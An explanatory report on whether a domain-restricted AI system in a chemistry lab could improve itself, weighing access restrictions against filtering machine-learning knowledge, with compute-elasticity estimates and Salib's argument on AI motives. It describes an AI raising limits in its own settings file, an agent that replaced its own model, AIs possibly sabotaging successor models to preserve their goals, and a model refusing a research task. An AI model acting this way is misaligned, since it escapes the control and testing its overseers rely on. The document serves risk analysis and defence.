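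A system with access to its own files can change itself even if it knows nothing about machine learning. Suppose a limit in a settings file stops the system from loading a long list of crystal structures. It raises the limit, as it would for any other program. But the file belongs to the model itself, so the system has changed how much text it can take in, without knowing what a language model is. It could go further by trial and error if it had a score to guide it, and a chemistry laboratory can supply many scores because every simulation can be compared with a measurement. If the laboratory can't remove the access, it should restore the approved files before each job so that changes don't accumulate.

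A system with neither knowledge nor access can still improve, because the staff collect its results and use them for training. The laboratory wants this improvement. Stricter limits on the system would hardly affect this process, so the remaining protection has to come from the people who prepare the data and approve the new model.

### Research effort and compute

Whether a system can improve itself is a separate question from how much it could improve. A change that saves 2% of the running time is less worrying than one that leads to a long series of larger changes. How much a system could improve depends partly on how well skill can make up for a shortage of compute.

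Economists have studied this for whole AI companies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

$$F(C, L) = \left(\gamma\, C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)\, L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $F$ is the effective amount of research, $C$ is the compute available for experiments, $L$ is the thinking that people or AI systems contribute, and $\gamma$ sets the importance of compute. The elasticity $\sigma$ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is above 1, compute and thinking are substitutes, and a company short of chips can make up for it with better ideas. If it is below 1, they are complements, like taxis and drivers, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. (At exactly 1 the function becomes $C^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$.)

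To estimate $\sigma$, Whitfill and Wu assumed that companies buy the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research they want to do. The mix should then follow the relative price:

$$\ln\frac{C}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

where $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ the wage and $r$ the price of compute. They had 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got $\sigma = 2.58$, which makes compute and thinking strong substitutes.

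Replacing compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models lowered the estimate to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

The two estimates differ because they use prices that moved in opposite directions. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which is consistent with computation and staff being substitutes. But models grew so quickly that a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments instead of switching to more staff, which is consistent with the two being complements.

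The data are too weak to decide between the estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect assumes that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful, because *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs, although the two figures may not cover the same things. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently.

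The next table shows why the value matters. It assumes that $\gamma$ is one half and that AI multiplies the amount of thinking by 100 while compute, or the number of experiments, stays the same. The value of 0.7 comes from labour and capital in US manufacturing. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes the research organisation Epoch AI, which uses that figure to argue that AI research may well have a similar bottleneck.

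| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Research with 100 times the thinking | Most that any amount of thinking could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times as much | No limit |
| 0.89 | 7 times | 325 times |
| 0.7 | 3.7 times | 5 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

An elasticity just below 1 technically makes the inputs complements, but the limit is then so high that it might not matter in practice.

### What later work adds

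No better estimate of $\sigma$ seems to have appeared in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. They suggest randomly varying how much labour and compute research teams get or, much more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Chan and colleagues also consider the evidence mixed and think the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI might get better at this.

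Other papers assume a value. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, which concerns returns to compute and is not an estimate of $\sigma$.

There is more direct evidence that good judgement can save compute. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave AI models eight research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same coding agent carried them out in every case. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one graphics chip. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best human expert on each problem, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. (It refused one of the eight problems.)

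This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the models' final scores, regardless of compute, have doubled only every 14.6 months. The experiments were small, so they can't show whether judgement could replace experiments on the largest models.

This is another reason for the laboratory not to rely on a compute quota. If efficiency kept doubling every three months, a quota would have to shrink to a sixteenth of its size over a year to have the same effect on each year's best model. The chemistry system's own efficiency should stay roughly the same while its weights are fixed, but an update could raise it.

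The production function is also unreliable for predicting what happens without any access. With an elasticity of 2.58, it predicts some research even with no compute, but a system can't retrain itself without compute.

### Whether one improvement leads to the next

Suppose a first change raises the system's score by 5 points and each later change adds a fixed multiple of the previous gain. If the multiple is 0.2, the total gain approaches 6.25 points. If it is 0.9, the total approaches 50 points, and if it is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

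Probably only a small fraction of a domain-restricted system's gains help it to improve AI, because getting better at predicting crystal structures doesn't make it much better at designing training runs. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction between narrow and broad capabilities. The feedback loop depends only on the abilities that help to improve AI, so a system could get much better at other work without speeding up its own improvement.

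Even general-purpose models may not have reached the point where the process sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues measure progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. By their rough calculation, a one-point gain would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the process to sustain itself, and the actual increase has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. They stress that both numbers are very uncertain and that the 9% has been rising.

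Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, offers a way to put a number on the value of restricting knowledge. In this model, research consists of many tasks that complement one another, and AI can do a share $\alpha$ of them. However much compute runs the AI, total research can't exceed what people would achieve alone multiplied by

$$(1-\alpha)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

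Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61, borrowed from an earlier model of AI and the economy, with a range from 0 to 0.83. This elasticity applies to substitution between research tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with Whitfill and Wu's estimates. At 0.61, an AI that can do a fifth of the tasks can speed up research by at most 1.8 times. The limit rises to 5.9 times for half the tasks and about 370 times for nine tenths. A system that knows little machine learning might stay near the lowest of these limits even with an enormous amount of compute.

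Tadepalli finds that a self-sustaining acceleration also requires AI to become more efficient, so that the same chips do more research. Fast progress on one condition can't make up for slow progress on the other. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli doesn't regard that figure as a probability because the inputs are so uncertain. If the model is roughly right, withholding either machine learning knowledge or the compute to use it could prevent a runaway process as long as the restriction held, though a single harmful change needs far less of either.

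### Motive

A system with both access and know-how might still leave itself alone. If $M$ is the event that it deliberately tries to improve itself, the chance of deliberate self-improvement is

$$P(A) \times P(K \mid A) \times P(M \mid A, K)$$

Many writers on AI risk put the last factor close to 1, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that it could be much lower, because an AI considering its own improvement would have the same reason people do to worry that a more capable AI might have goals that conflict with its own.

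Salib's example is an AI trained to make paper clips. It was rewarded for bending metal during training, so it may have come to value bending metal rather than making paper clips. If it retrains itself with the same rewards, the new version may discover that casting metal is faster than bending it, and come to value casting instead. Its designers would consider this an improvement, but the original would see the new version as a competitor for metal. The original can't just copy its real goal into the new version, because that goal is spread over billions of weights that neither people nor the AI knows how to read.

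The argument depends on the order in which AI systems acquire three abilities: recognising this danger, improving themselves, and making sure that an improved version keeps their goals. Salib expects this order because most people can understand the danger, few can advance machine learning, and nobody has solved the problem of preserving goals. An AI at roughly human level would therefore stop improving itself until it had solved that problem. If it could solve the problem before it recognised any danger, it would have no reason to stop.

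*Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM* is an online discussion of the same idea ("foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement). People replying there dispute the comparison with humans. They argue that an AI could examine itself and experiment on copies, and that it would be making something similar to itself, whereas humans are trying to control something alien. An AI might also accept some change in its goals, because a much more powerful successor that shared its most important goals could achieve more than an original that never improved.

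Many improvements also pose little threat to a system's goals. Salib accepts that faster hardware is relatively low-risk, though not risk-free. A better file editor, like the one the coding agent SICA wrote for itself, seems safer still. So even a cautious system could have reason to change much of its scaffold.

Events since 2024 haven't matched Salib's prediction that progress would level off around human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". On TasteVal's research problems, the best model has passed the human experts and the trend has accelerated. Salib's claim about motives could still be true, because people decide to build the next model and assign AI systems to help. But a system's reluctance, if there is any, offers little protection while its developers want the improvement.

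Salib's argument doesn't cover accidental self-modification, because a system has no reason to fear a change that it doesn't recognise as a change to itself. Irregular's agent replaced the model it ran on while trying to fix an application, and the chemistry system that edits a settings file would be in the same position. Salib excludes tool-like systems that have no model of their own goals, which may well include a chemistry system. Salib also allows that self-improvement could happen by accident, but regards this as less reliable than deliberate research. Even one accident would be a problem for a laboratory that wants its system to stay as tested.

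Restricting knowledge could also weaken whatever caution a system has. A system can see a danger in retraining only if it knows that training can change its goals, and a filter that removes texts on machine learning and alignment would remove most explanations of this. The filter would lower $P(K \mid A)$ but might raise $P(M \mid A, K)$.

A strong motive to stay the same would also have drawbacks. Salib suggests that AI systems might sabotage people's attempts to build better ones by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. A chemistry system with that motive could interfere with its own monthly updates.

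### Checking, cost and reversibility

The laboratory can test an access restriction by trying to break it. An administrator logs in with the system's account, tries to overwrite a weight file and start a training job, and checks whether both attempts fail. This takes minutes but covers only the routes someone thought to try.

Showing that a system doesn't know something is much harder than showing that it does. If a system fails 300 separate tasks in model training, the tester can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1% and the system could make 100 independent attempts, it would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

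Filtering knowledge and restricting access burden different people. Only the developer can filter the pre-training data, so a laboratory that buys a finished model also gets whatever knowledge the model has. The developer can spread the cost of filtering over many customers, but each of them gets a less useful system. Access restrictions burden the laboratory itself, mostly by taking staff time to set up accounts and approve updates. Its chemists lose little, because they seldom need the system to rewrite itself.

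If researchers need help with machine learning, a laboratory that relies on access restrictions can let its AI system work on a separate neural network while keeping the system's own files locked. A laboratory whose model has been filtered to remove machine learning knowledge could use a general-purpose model on another machine. Using a second model works well for an occasional question but is awkward if most projects involve neural networks.

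An administrator can lift or restore an access restriction in a minute. That makes it easy to correct a rule that blocks legitimate work, but also easy to switch off a rule and forget about it. A knowledge restriction is harder to remove by mistake, although a careless update could do it. Once the system has learned the restricted subject, the only dependable way to restore the restriction is to go back to an earlier copy of the weights and lose everything else the system has learned since.

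Restoring an access restriction doesn't undo what the system did while the restriction was lifted. If the system changed its weights while it had write access, locking the files again preserves the changed version. So whichever restriction the laboratory chooses, it also needs a copy of the approved model stored where the system has never had write access.
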